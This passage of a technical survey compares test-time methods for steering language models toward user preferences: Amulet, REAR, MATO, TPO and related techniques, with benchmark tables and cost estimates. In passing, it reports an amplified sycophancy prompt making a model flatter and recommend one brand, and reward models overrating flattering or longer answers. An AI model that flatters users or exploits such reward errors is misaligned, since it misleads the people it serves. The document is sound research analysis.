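The formula for k shows that the policy does not converge with these settings. When α equals λ, each update adds about 1/t to k, so k grows without limit, but so slowly that it would need nearly 13,000 rounds to reach 10. If α is smaller than λ, k converges to α / (λ − α). If α is larger, k grows much faster. With α = 4 and λ = 2, it would be about 115 at T = 60.

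Zhang and colleagues tested 0 to 100 iterations in steps of 20. The scores rose most between 0 and 20, usually peaked between 40 and 80, and then declined. The researchers suspect that too many iterations overfit the utility, which only approximates the user's real preference. The formula fits this pattern, because k already reaches 3.5 at T = 20 and changes little afterwards. Extra iterations only amplify the estimate of what the user wants, without refining it.

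In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B with a request for creative answers, α and λ were varied separately. As each setting increased, the score rose until the setting reached about 2, fell until about 4 and then levelled off. If the other setting stayed at 2, this also makes sense, because raising α increases k and raising λ reduces it, and either change can take k away from a good middle value.

The test of η is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues report that the score rose sharply with η, then declined slowly. But with α = λ = 2, changing η from 2 to 20 raises k at T = 60 only from 4.52 to 4.65. The sharp rise may have come from testing values of η near zero, or from using different values for the other settings.

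### Two older relatives

The same line appears in classifier-free guidance, a technique that comes from image generation. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. In the notation above, the rule is

log new probability = log π₀ + γ × (log π₁ − log π₀) + constant

This equals Amulet's result with γ = 1 + k, so Amulet at T = 60 corresponds to guidance of strength about 5.6. The prompt can be anything the text should follow, such as a question or a set of instructions. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance improved several families of models about as much as doubling their parameter count. In their test, 75% of human judges preferred the guided answers of GPT4All, an open assistant, to its ordinary ones. Even so, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that few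 developers use the technique when they run large language models.

One variant runs the model with a negative prompt instead of no prompt. The negative prompt describes what the text should avoid, and the program steers the text away from that description.

Contrastive decoding scores each token by its log-probability under a strong "expert" model minus its log-probability under a weak "amateur". *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives the large and small versions of GPT-2 as a typical pair. The subtraction is meant to remove faults that are most pronounced in weak models.

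A difference of logarithms can be large for a token that makes no sense, so *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) limits the choice to tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's.

Amplifying a prompt creates the same problem. Suppose a preference prompt raises a strange token's probability from 0.0005% to 0.01%, and a sensible one's from 50% to 60%. The strange token's probability grows 20-fold, while the sensible one's grows by a fifth. With k = 4.63, the program would choose the strange token about 99% of the time, although the prompted model would choose it once in 10,000 cases. A filter that removes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability would prevent this. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds such a filter to classifier-free guidance, but Amulet's published algorithm has none.

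### REAR: amplifying the choice between answers

Another way to keep strange tokens out is to leave the model's word choices alone and amplify the preference only when comparing its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, short for "realignment reward", do this with a score for texts that the model has written with an ordinary preference prompt:

score(answer) = Σ over tokens [(1 − w) × log π₀ + w × log π₁]

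With w = 1, the score is the answer's log-probability under the prompted model. A larger w gives more weight to the prompt's effect. The default is 20, which corresponds to k = 19, about four times Amulet's multiplier. A weight this large would ruin a text if it applied to every token choice, but here it can only change which finished answer is chosen.

Suppose the student asks for a polite letter. A curt reply has a log-probability of −10 without the prompt and −12 with it, and an apology has −14 without it and −13 with it. The curt reply is still more probable under the prompted model. But at w = 20, the curt reply scores −50 and the apology scores 6, because the prompt raised the apology's probability and lowered the curt reply's.

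Zhang, Wang and colleagues say on their conference slides that general models are good at answering questions but bad at recognising preferences. The theory behind REAR splits the reward that a model implicitly maximises into one part for the question and another for the preference. This split always exists because the proof defines the preference part as the scaled difference between the implicit rewards of the prompted and unprompted models. As with linear alignment, only experiments can show whether this difference matches what a user meant.

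The score also adds up over tokens with no correction for length, so long answers could have an advantage. For example, if each token of an answer has a log-probability of −0.5 with the prompt and −0.55 without it, every further token adds 0.45 to the score at w = 20.

The score is a sum, so it also works for unfinished answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use it in best-of-16 sampling and in a tree search. The tree search extends partial answers line by line and keeps a varied set of high-scoring ones. It resembles chunk-level beam search, which compares a tuned model with an untuned one, but this search uses a prompt instead of tuning.

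The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three columns come from PrefEval, which tests whether a model follows preferences from earlier in a conversation. Multifaceted Bench scores answers against criteria written for each question.

| Method | Stated preference | Multiple choice | Implied preference | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference prompt, greedy choice | 67.0 | 71.5 | 12.0 | 75.3 |
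| Linear alignment | 64.2 | 78.0 | 12.8 | 75.6 |
| Amulet | 68.5 | 70.4 | 13.1 | 75.4 |
| Best-of-16, the model judges its own answers | 69.0 | 74.7 | 12.9 | 76.1 |
| Best-of-16 with REAR | 74.1 | 78.2 | 16.2 | 76.3 |
| Tree search with REAR | 77.7 | 78.6 | 19.1 | 76.8 |

Linear alignment and Amulet generate only one answer, so the fairest comparison is between the two versions of best-of-16. REAR led by 3 to 5 points on PrefEval, but by only 0.2 on Multifaceted Bench. It outperformed a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on three of four tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B and the same w, tree search raised the score for stated preferences from 74.6 to 86.4.

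As w rose, answers followed the stated preference better but became less helpful, and the overall score usually peaked when w was near 20.

The preference can also concern how the model reasons, not only its style. On 500 mathematics problems, REAR with an instruction to work rigorously and double-check the result reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for greedy choice. A plain instruction to solve the problem step by step gave 81.8%. Telling the model that it was a creative fiction writer gave 74.8%, so an unrelated instruction brought almost no gain.

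### MATO: several preferences at once

A user may want an answer to be expert, friendly and short, and a model that reads all of this in one prompt may neglect a part of it. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, measure the effect of each preference separately. For every token, their program does the following:

1. Run the model without preferences, with each preference alone, and with all of them in one prompt.
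2. For each preference, add up the log-ratio between its probabilities and the unprompted ones over the tokens written so far.
3. Multiply each preference's initial weight by exp(−total / τ) and rescale the weights to add up to one.
4. Raise the probabilities for each single preference to the power of its weight, and multiply them all together with those from the combined prompt.
5. Run Amulet's rounds on the result and draw a token.

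Step 3 shifts weight toward preferences with lower totals. If two preferences start with equal weights and have totals of 3 and 1, their new weights at the default τ = 1 are 12% and 88%.

The totals are comparable only if a given log-ratio reflects the same degree of satisfaction for every preference. A request to write like a pirate may shift probabilities much more than a request for accuracy, so it could reach a high total and be given less weight without being better satisfied. In a check against two AI judges, the totals ranked the preferences in the same order as the judges in 66% to 72% of cases. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish agreement with people.

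Their main test used 945 questions, each with four preferences. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference, and the table gives the averages. OPAD is the method of Zhu and colleagues, who criticised linear alignment's gradient estimate.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 2.58 | 3.66 | 2.78 | 3.36 |
| Preference prompt | 2.78 | 4.19 | 3.07 | 3.97 |
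| Linear alignment | 2.80 | 4.19 | 2.78 | 3.87 |
| Amulet | 2.31 | 3.79 | 2.06 | 2.92 |
| OPAD | 2.97 | 4.28 | 2.99 | 4.03 |
| MATO | 2.99 | 4.30 | 3.23 | 4.08 |

MATO comes first on every model, though its lead over OPAD is tiny on the two Qwen models. It helps more with whichever preference an answer serves worst. On Llama-3.2-1B, the average score for that preference rose from 2.00 with the prompt alone to 2.25. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers scoring at least 3 on all four preferences rose from 66% to 73%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stricter judge, scored the answers, that share was 42% for both methods.

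MATO's advantage over the plain prompt grows with the number of preferences. MATO averaged 4.33 against the prompt's 4.31 with two preferences, and 3.88 against 3.51 with six. Luo and colleagues themselves say that a prompt may be the better choice for two to four preferences when speed matters.

Amulet did worse than the prompt alone on all four models, and worse than no preferences at all on three. If the baseline kept Amulet's published settings, the strength of the amplification is a likelier cause than Amulet's design for a single preference, which Luo and colleagues blame. Linear alignment and OPAD also received all the preferences in one prompt, and neither fell nearly as far. MATO runs the same rounds with α = 0.5 and λ = 1, which gives k = 0.93 after its 80 rounds, a fifth of Amulet's 4.63. Since k can't exceed 1 with MATO's settings, the lower scores Luo and colleagues saw with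 more rounds may be chance variation.

MATO also makes the text less random. In step 4, the powers add up to two, because the combined prompt has a power of one and the weights add up to one. If no preference had any effect, the product would be the square of the original probabilities, equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. The rounds in step 5 would lower the temperature further, to about 0.34. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing more probable words rather than from handling preferences better.

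### Limits of amplifying a prompt

If the model ignores a preference prompt, π₁ equals π₀ and the shift is zero, so amplifying it has no effect. Zhang and colleagues mention a refusal that is the same with and without the prompt. They advise users to reword a prompt that has no visible effect.

A preference can also lose its effect in a long conversation. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues put five extra turns between a stated preference and the question, the score with greedy choice fell from 67.0 to 13.3. The score for tree search with REAR fell from 77.7 to 33.4, and to 7.2 after 100 turns. REAR recovered part of the loss, but it can only choose among the answers the model generates.

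Amulet also says that the simple prompt should already improve the answers, but its results suggest that this isn't strictly necessary. On Llama-3.2-1B, the prompt slightly lowered the scores for all four preferences, yet Amulet raised them well above the unprompted model's. But likelihood beam search raised them by similar amounts, so the small model may have benefited only from less random text.

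Amplifying a preference does not give the model new knowledge. The Amulet paper includes a question about which language has the most speakers without being an official language of the United States. The country had no official language at the time, so the answer was English. Llama-3.1-8B answered Arabic when given no preference, Hindi when asked to be concise, Arabic again with linear alignment, and Mandarin with Amulet. The amplified answers were shorter and sounded more certain but were still wrong.

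Users also need access to the model's token probabilities. Linear alignment, Amulet and MATO require the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, for two or more prompts. REAR needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens in the written answers, with and without the preference.

### When amplification distorts the text

Strong amplification can make a model produce words that don't exist, as one of Llama-3.1-8B's answers in the Amulet paper shows. When asked for a verbose answer about avoiding travel scams, the model gave practical advice with the prompt alone, and linear alignment produced the same text word for word. With Amulet, the model called protecting one's data an "incessant and unwavelmable task" for "peripatetic individuals". A model builds rare words from several tokens, so at each position amplification can promote a token that looks elaborate but doesn't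 fit the others.

A request for sycophancy made the model's answer one-sided as well as flattering. With the prompt alone, the model listed several brands when asked for the best mobile phone brand. With Amulet, its answer began "Friend extraordinary individual such as yourself" and recommended Samsung's Galaxy series as "the paragon of mobile phone excellence". Zhang and colleagues warn that people could also use the method to strengthen prompts that seek harmful text.

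MATO's weaker amplification doesn't prevent such faults entirely. With a high weight on humour, a story about nuclear physics opens with "AhAh!" and contains the phrase "a Atom". When the task was to write a sentence using the words "bench", "kid", "line", "ride" and "sit", MATO's answer started with "The bench kid line ride sit", but GPT-4o still gave it between 3 and 5 points on every preference. Automatic scores for following a preference can therefore fail to reflect errors that a reader would notice at once.

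Tests of related techniques suggest that light steering can improve fluency but heavy steering severely damages it. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested guidance in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. Perplexity, measured with GPT-2, was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5 on all seven tasks. At a weight of 4, it was 3.6 to 11.2 times as high.

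*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) describes a similar pattern when the signal added to the logits is cruder and comes from the word sequences of a particular book or collection. With *Don Quixote* as the source, a weight of 0.1 reduced perplexity from 43 to 21, but a weight of 0.8 raised it above 1,500. With scientific papers as the source, fluency collapsed at a weight of only 0.15. A weight that works for one style can be far too high for another, but Amulet's multiplier is the same for every prompt unless the user changes the settings.

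## Test-time preference optimisation: revising whole answers

Test-time preference optimisation (TPO) intervenes only after the language model has finished several answers. A reward model scores them, and the language model then explains in writing why the best answer beat the worst and rewrites the best one. Li and colleagues released the method in January 2025 and presented it at ICML later that year. Because TPO only exchanges text with the language model, it can also steer a model behind a commercial interface, which linear alignment can't do.

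### One question, step by step

TPO has two main settings: the width N, which is the number of answers per round, and the depth D, which is the number of rounds of revision. One example in the paper starts from the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The program works as follows:

1. Sample N answers, score them with the reward model, and store the answers and scores in a cache.
2. Take the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers from the cache. In the example, the best answer describes wells, rainwater, natural sources, desalination and fog nets. The worst is a single sentence about digging a hole or collecting morning dew.
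3. Show the model the question and both answers, labelled "chosen" and "rejected", and ask it to explain the choice. Li and colleagues call the explanation the textual loss. Here the model calls the chosen answer comprehensive and practical, and the rejected one oversimplified.
4. Ask the model to turn this critique into instructions for improving the chosen answer. These are the textual gradient. Here they are to add real examples, discuss the limits of each method, give practical tips and cite sources.
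5. Have the model write N new versions that follow the instructions, score them and add them to the cache.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until D rounds are complete, then return the highest-scoring answer in the cache.

The model writes N × (D + 1) answers in total. With the usual settings of N = 5 and D = 2, it writes 15 answers, plus two critiques and two sets of instructions.

The revised desert answer keeps the five methods and adds a place or a people to each, such as rainwater harvesting in the Negev and fog nets in the Atacama. It also recommends water-efficient appliances, which would not help someone lost in a desert. It cites no sources and adds no new limitations, so the model followed only two of its own four instructions.

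No step in the method checks facts. The revised answer attributes Petra's location to a natural oasis, although the city relied heavily on dams, cisterns and channels that its inhabitants built. In another example, about AI tools for 2D animation, the instructions include a request for prices, and the model gives a price of $20.99 a month without looking it up.

The model also never receives the reward model's scores. It is told which answer won and has to guess why. In the animation example, the winning answer lists seven programs, but its descriptions of four of them mention no AI features. The critique praises the wider choice without mentioning this.

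### What "gradient" means here

In ordinary training, the gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. TPO takes its terminology, and its prompts for steps 4 and 5, from TextGrad, a 2024 framework that treats written feedback as if it were a gradient. But the instructions in step 4 have no slope, and nothing sets a step size.

Li and colleagues describe the difference with two symbols. The probability of an answer y to a question x depends on the weights θ and on the context φ, which is any further text in the prompt:

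p(y | φ; θ, x)

Unlike RLHF and DPO, which change θ, TPO changes φ by putting the new instructions into the prompt. This amounts to writing a separate preference prompt for each question. Li and colleagues also call the process "test-time training", but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the next question starts from the same model.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the gradient analogy in a related setting, where a model revises a general instruction for a whole set of problems. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators. In some runs, they gave the model wrong solutions to learn from. A real gradient based on wrong solutions would point the wrong way, but they found no significant fall in accuracy. Their tests could reliably detect only large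 effects, so a small fall remains possible.

Melcer and colleagues think written feedback mostly supplies general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely depends on the particular question. Something similar may happen in TPO, since almost any answer could use more examples, tips and sources. Researchers could test this by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" and checking whether revision still improves the answers.

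### Results on large models

The main test used Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, a model trained to imitate example answers but not trained on preferences. Li and colleagues compared it with two preference-trained models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a DPO version of the SFT model. They trained the DPO version using the main TPO reward model to pick the better and worse answers.

Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to 500 demanding questions over those of an early GPT-4. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems. All figures are percentages.

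| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 61.8 |
| SFT followed by DPO | 50.4 | 23.1 | 32.3 | 63.4 |
| Instruct | 59.0 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 66.4 |
| SFT with TPO, D = 2, N = 5 | 69.7 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 71.2 |
| The same with a second reward model | 70.5 | 39.5 | 33.2 | 70.0 |
| SFT with TPO, D = 5, N = 20 | 77.5 | 55.7 | 37.8 | 71.8 |

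The comparison with DPO is the most informative, because both methods start from the same model and use the same reward model. TPO scores 19 points higher on Arena-Hard and 8 points higher on MATH-500, but it selects from 15 answers to each question, while the DPO model generates only one. Part of TPO's lead must come from this selection, although a GPT-4 judge preferred TPO to the best of 60 ordinary answers in 57.5% of comparisons.

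Longer answers probably explain another part of the improvement. With two rounds of TPO, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval rises by 24 points, but the length-corrected rate rises by only 5 and stays below that of the Instruct model. The Arena-Hard scores are also raw win rates, so the rise from 44.1 to about 70 may overstate the improvement. Length is less likely to explain the gain on MATH-500, where answers are either right or wrong.

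TPO also helped models that already had preference training. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 59.0 to 69.5 on Arena-Hard and from 66.4 to 71.6 on MATH-500. Mistral-Small-Instruct, with 22 billion parameters, rose from 53.8 to 72.2 on Arena-Hard and from 57.6 to 62.2 on MATH-500. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 45.7 to 53.4, a larger gain than either Llama model made with the same settings.

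Some of the other reported results are partly circular. Results on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, are average scores from FsfairX, the reward model that guided most of the TPO runs. The SFT model's score on HH-RLHF rose from −4.1 to −0.6, but this is weak evidence, like the higher reward reported for ARGS. The run with the second reward model is better evidence, because FsfairX did not guide it and the score still rose to 0.1. But two reward models can make the same error, such as scoring long answers too highly.

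### The rejected answer, width and depth

To test whether the comparison in step 3 matters, Li and colleagues ran a control called revision, in which the model critiques and refines the best answer in the cache without seeing a rejected one. On the SFT model, revision also raised the average reward score, and TPO did clearly better only from the second round on. On the models with preference training, revision added little, while TPO continued to help. A model can therefore find the most obvious improvements by itself, and contrast with a rejected answer helps after that. The same reward model guided the runs and produced these scores, so the control doesn't show how much the rejected answer adds to real quality.

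Width and depth can partly replace each other. On HH-RLHF, three combinations reached about the same reward score:

| Answers per round (N) | Rounds of revision (D) | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 45 |
| 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 25 |

Narrow, deep runs need fewer answers, but each round has to wait for the one before. Increasing the width from 5 to 20 raised the scores until they levelled off. The first round always brought the largest gain, so Li and colleagues used two rounds for most benchmarks. The largest setting, with D = 5 and N = 20, produces 120 answers, eight times as many as the usual setting. That added 7.8 points on Arena-Hard but only 0.6 on MATH-500, or three problems out of 500.

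TPO also reduced the variation in scores among a model's answers to the same question. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a model with steadier scores is less likely to produce an unexpected harmful answer. The reduced variation may also help explain why later rounds add less, because selecting the best candidate makes less difference when all the candidates score about the same.

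### When revision fails

TPO made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers worse, and their average reward score on HH-RLHF fell over successive rounds. Li and colleagues conclude that a model must be good at following instructions before it can interpret a critique and act on it. They suggest that training smaller models specifically for these steps might help.

TPO keeps the unrevised answers in its cache, so the answer it returns can never score lower than the best of them. If every revision scores lower than that, the user gets the same answer as with best-of-N, after a longer wait.

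The cache doesn't protect against errors in the reward model. If one of the overrated flattering letters from the email example were among the first N answers, TPO would label it "chosen", and the model would explain its merits and write N more versions of it. Best-of-N could return the same letter, but it wouldn't generate others like it. The critique might point out that the letter never mentions the late assignment and lead to a better version, but TPO would return that version only if it also scored higher. TPO is therefore as exposed to over-optimisation as the search methods, and its written explanations can make a bad choice sound reasonable.

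### Revising one part at a time

Later tests suggest that an 8-billion-parameter model can sometimes benefit from TPO. In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present their own method, textual model predictive control (TMPC). They also ran four rounds of TPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that had failed before. One task was to translate passages of Chinese literature, using a reward model they had trained for it. A separate automatic measure scored the translations (higher is better).

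| Method | Into English | Into Russian | Into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| TPO | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| TMPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |

TPO improved the English and Russian translations and slightly worsened the German ones. Choosing among many candidates can't by itself explain the gain in Russian, since the best of 60 ordinary translations scored only 84.9. In German, the share of sentences with no counterpart in the other language rose from 4.4% to 6.8%. Such sentences usually mean that a translation has left something out or added something.

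Wang and colleagues blame rewriting whole answers. Each round can change every sentence, so the number of possible revisions is enormous, and repairing one passage may spoil another. TMPC instead stores the parts that scored well, such as single sentences of a translation, and has the model build the next version around them. When Wang and colleagues reduced TMPC to one stored part and treated the whole text as one segment, the English translations no longer improved from round to round. This supports their criticism, although the reduced version also lacked TPO's written critiques.

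In a test with 500 short Python problems, the stored parts were solutions to individual unit tests. TMPC solved 61% of the problems, compared with 48% for TPO after four rounds, and extra rounds of TPO helped only slightly. The unit tests that guided the revisions also decided the final score, so these figures measure how well each method uses feedback, not how well it would do on problems without tests.

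### Combining several answers

Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI, object that TPO works in a "linear, unstructured fashion" because it revises a single candidate. One answer may be the clearest and another the most accurate, and TPO has no step that combines them. Their method, TSAN, adds one:

1. Sample several answers and put the four with the highest reward scores into one numbered list.
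2. Have the model analyse the strengths and weaknesses of each.
3. Have the model use this analysis to write a single new answer that combines the best parts.
4. Critique the new answer, write four revisions of it, score them all, and choose the four best answers so far for the next round.

The name is another analogy, taken from self-attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh the tokens in its input against each other. TSAN's "attention scores" are paragraphs of written analysis, and it uses no numerical weights to set how much each answer contributes.

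Mo and colleagues also ran TPO, so their paper is a partial replication. They used three rounds on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B-SFT and five on gpt-oss-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. XSTest measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar.

| Test | Llama SFT | With TPO | With TSAN | gpt-oss-20B | With TPO | With TSAN |
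|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 3.0 | 18.0 | 18.6 | 61.6 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 4.9 | 20.2 | 17.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| Arena-Hard 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| XSTest | 75.2 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| MATH-500 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

TPO raised every score for the Llama model, which confirms the direction of the original results. The size of the gains is hard to compare because the unrevised model solved 22.0% of MATH-500 here and 61.8% in the original study. Compression alone is unlikely to cause such a large fall, so the two teams probably used different prompts, length limits or grading.

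On the Llama model, TSAN leads on Arena-Hard 2 and XSTest, while TPO leads on mathematics and the raw AlpacaEval score. On gpt-oss-20B, TSAN leads on all five tests. Mo and colleagues also found that the reward score rose when TSAN compared four answers instead of two or three. That fits their explanation, but a larger set of answers is also more likely to include one very good one.

A fairly small newer model can therefore run TPO without breaking down, but it gains much less than the older 70-billion-parameter models did. With TPO, it solved five fewer problems on MATH-500, which could be chance. Its average reward on HH-RLHF also fell, from 1.63 to 1.44. If the same reward model guided TPO and scored the results, this drop should hardly be possible, because TPO returns the highest-scoring answer in its cache. Mo and colleagues may have returned the latest revision instead.

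TSAN also improved the reward scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during the first few rounds. Mo and colleagues suggest that a weak model can compare concrete answers more easily than it can follow an abstract critique of its own work. However, TSAN doesn't solve the problem of length. On Qwen-3-Plus, a commercial model, it raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 68.4% to 71.7% but lowered the length-corrected rate from 65.1% to 57.6%.

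### Feedback from the judge, and real gradients

In TPO, the reward model chooses between answers, and the language model's explanation of that choice is a guess. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) describes a related method in which the evaluator also gives the reason. The method keeps one best text and compares each new version with it. The evaluator picks the winner and states what was wrong, and the model is given all the feedback so far when it writes the next version. TPO's critique covers only the current best and worst answers. Lee and colleagues say that textual feedback "is not a literal gradient" and can be contradictory, so the process is not guaranteed to converge.

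They used the method to improve drawings, molecules and prompts rather than single chat answers. With Qwen3-8B, better prompts raised the score on HoVer, a test of checking claims against documents, from 35.3 to 60.0. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score rose only from 36.9 to 38.8. The process needs training examples with known results, which a user with a single question about the desert doesn't have.

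*∇-Reasoner* (2026) replaces the analogy with real gradient descent on the model's internal representations while it answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 71.0% of MATH-500, the best result among the test-time methods compared, including TPO. It needs access to the model's internals, whereas TPO needs only the model's text.

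## What each method costs to run

TPO generates 19 texts to produce one answer, while linear alignment generates only one but runs the model twice for every token. Comparing these methods requires counting model passes, reward-model calls, discarded text and memory. These counts alone don't determine speed, because a graphics card can often extend several texts in about the same time as one.

### Counting the work

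A forward pass here means one run of the language model on one text to compute the next token's logits. Plain decoding needs one pass per token, best-of-N needs N, and likelihood beam search of width W needs W. Chunk-level beam search needs W × K, where K is the number of continuations per partial answer. Linear alignment and Amulet each need two, one with the preference prompt and one without. With its usual settings, TPO needs one pass for every token of 15 answers and 4 critique texts.

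The table applies these rules to a 300-token answer, assuming that TPO's critiques and instructions are also 300 tokens long and that chunk-level search scores its candidates every 30 tokens.

| Method | Model passes | Reward-model calls | Texts written | Attention caches in use at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 300 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-16 | 4,800 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Likelihood beam search, width 16 | 4,800 | 0 | 16, with shared openings | 16 |
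| ARGS, 10 candidates per token | 300 | 3,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Chunk-level beam search, W = 4, K = 4 | 4,800 | 160 | 16, with shared openings | 16 |
| Linear alignment | 600 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Amulet, T = 60 | 600 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| TPO, N = 5, D = 2 | 5,700 | 15 | 15 answers and 4 critique texts | 5 |

The table doesn't include the computation for processing the prompt. This is usually quick because a model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, but linear alignment processes the question twice, and TPO's later prompts contain whole answers and critiques.

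Reward-model calls also vary in size. For best-of-16, the reward model processes 4,800 tokens of answers in 16 calls. Each of the 3,000 ARGS calls adds one new token, so each can take little compute if the reward model reuses its earlier calculations. If it processes the whole answer again each time, it processes more than 450,000 tokens in total.

Two methods that generate the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time to run. When Quamar and colleagues compared their blockwise search of width 1 with best-of-30, both methods generated 3,840 tokens per question. The blockwise search scored an average of 30 candidates in each of 4 blocks, so it made 120 reward-model calls instead of 30, and it had to wait for the scores after every block.

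Best-of-N can use fewer samples by stopping early. In *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, Singh and Chowdhury (2026) group the samples by final answer, weight them by reward, and use a statistical test to decide when to stop sampling. The test limits the probability of settling on an answer that isn't the dominant one. They report better accuracy than the baselines with substantially fewer tokens. The method needs final answers that a program can match, such as the result of a calculation, so it doesn't directly suit tasks like writing a letter to a professor.

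### Memory for the attention cache

A model stores vectors for each token it processes and reuses them to compute later tokens. Without this attention cache, it would have to process the whole text again for each new token. Llama-2-7B stores two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or half a gigabyte for a text of 1,000 tokens.

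The RTX 3090 Ti graphics card in the Amulet study has 24 GB of memory. Llama-2-7B's weights take up about 13.5 GB at two bytes each, leaving perhaps 11 GB, enough to cache about 21,000 tokens. Sixteen beams could then hold about 1,300 tokens each, and 32 beams about 650. The program also needs spare memory to copy caches when one partial answer replaces another. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found that their machine could handle at most 16 beams.

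Linear alignment needs only one extra cache. Gao and colleagues found that it raised average memory use from 14,129 to 15,347 MB for Vicuna-7B and from 15,306 to 15,553 MB for Mistral-7B. The increase is about five times as large for Vicuna, probably because Mistral's design needs only a quarter as much cache per token.

### Timings on one graphics card

Zhang and colleagues measured the average time Llama-2-7B took per token when asked for creative answers. RAIN, the slowest method they timed, has the model judge its own partial answers and go back to correct them. The last column scales these times to a 300-token answer.

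| Method | Milliseconds per token | Time for 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 21.3 | 6.4 seconds |
| Preference prompt | 21.5 | 6.4 seconds |
| Likelihood beam search, width 4 | 21.2 | 6.4 seconds |
| Likelihood beam search, width 8 | 28.2 | 8.4 seconds |
| Likelihood beam search, width 16 | 37.2 | 11.2 seconds |
| Linear alignment | 101.3 | 30.4 seconds |
| Amulet, T = 1 | 101.7 | 30.5 seconds |
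| Amulet, T = 60 | 112.8 | 33.8 seconds |
| RAIN | 1,932.5 | 9.7 minutes |

Linear alignment appears to take almost five times as long as plain decoding, although it needs only twice as many passes. Most of the difference comes from how well the code was optimised. Zhang and colleagues ran plain decoding, the preference prompt and beam search with the generation function of Transformers, a widely used software library that includes some optimisations. For linear alignment and RAIN, they used the original research code, which lacks parallel processing and efficient caching. They had not optimised their own Amulet code either.

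The table supports this explanation. With T = 1, Amulet is the same as a preference prompt, yet it takes 80 milliseconds longer. A second pass would add only about 21 milliseconds if it ran after the first, and it should add almost nothing if both ran together, since four beams took no longer than one text. The card has to read all 13.5 GB of weights from memory to produce a token, but it can use the same read for several texts.

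Gao and colleagues did run both passes together, on an A800 graphics card. Vicuna-7B slowed from 46 to 42.4 tokens per second, and Mistral-7B slowed by even less. Plain decoding was about equally fast in the two studies, so the different cards can't explain the other study's fivefold slowdown. For a single user, a well-written implementation of linear alignment should therefore take about 10% longer than plain decoding.

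Amulet's other 59 rounds add 11 milliseconds per token. Replacing the rounds with the single addition derived earlier could save nearly all of that time. Better code might also make RAIN faster, but RAIN would still generate a lot of text that it later discards.

Methods that combine the logits of different models can be slower because the hardware must read each model's weights. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a method that mixes logits from models with different vocabularies. On a newer graphics card, the method took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the base model when run with default settings. A faster mode took about twice as long as the base model and kept about 80% of the safety benefit. Proxy tuning, which uses the logits of small tuned and untuned models to guide a large one, had a slowdown in the same range as the default settings.

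### Making reward guidance faster

ARGS is slow because it calls the reward model separately for each of its ten candidate tokens. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with FaRMA, a reward model that scores every possible next token in one pass over the text so far.

Its training alternates between the usual Bradley–Terry loss and a second condition, that the score of an unfinished text should equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. If the model met this condition exactly, the score of an unfinished text would equal the reward of the best answer that could follow it. Checking the condition with an ordinary reward model would take a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary.

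The table shows the average number of calls per summary and the total time for 100 summaries. CARDS, another reward-guided method, resamples a segment of text until its score is high enough. The language model had 1 billion parameters, and the reward models started from the same model.

| Method | Language-model calls | Reward-model calls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | not reported | 0 | 2 minutes |
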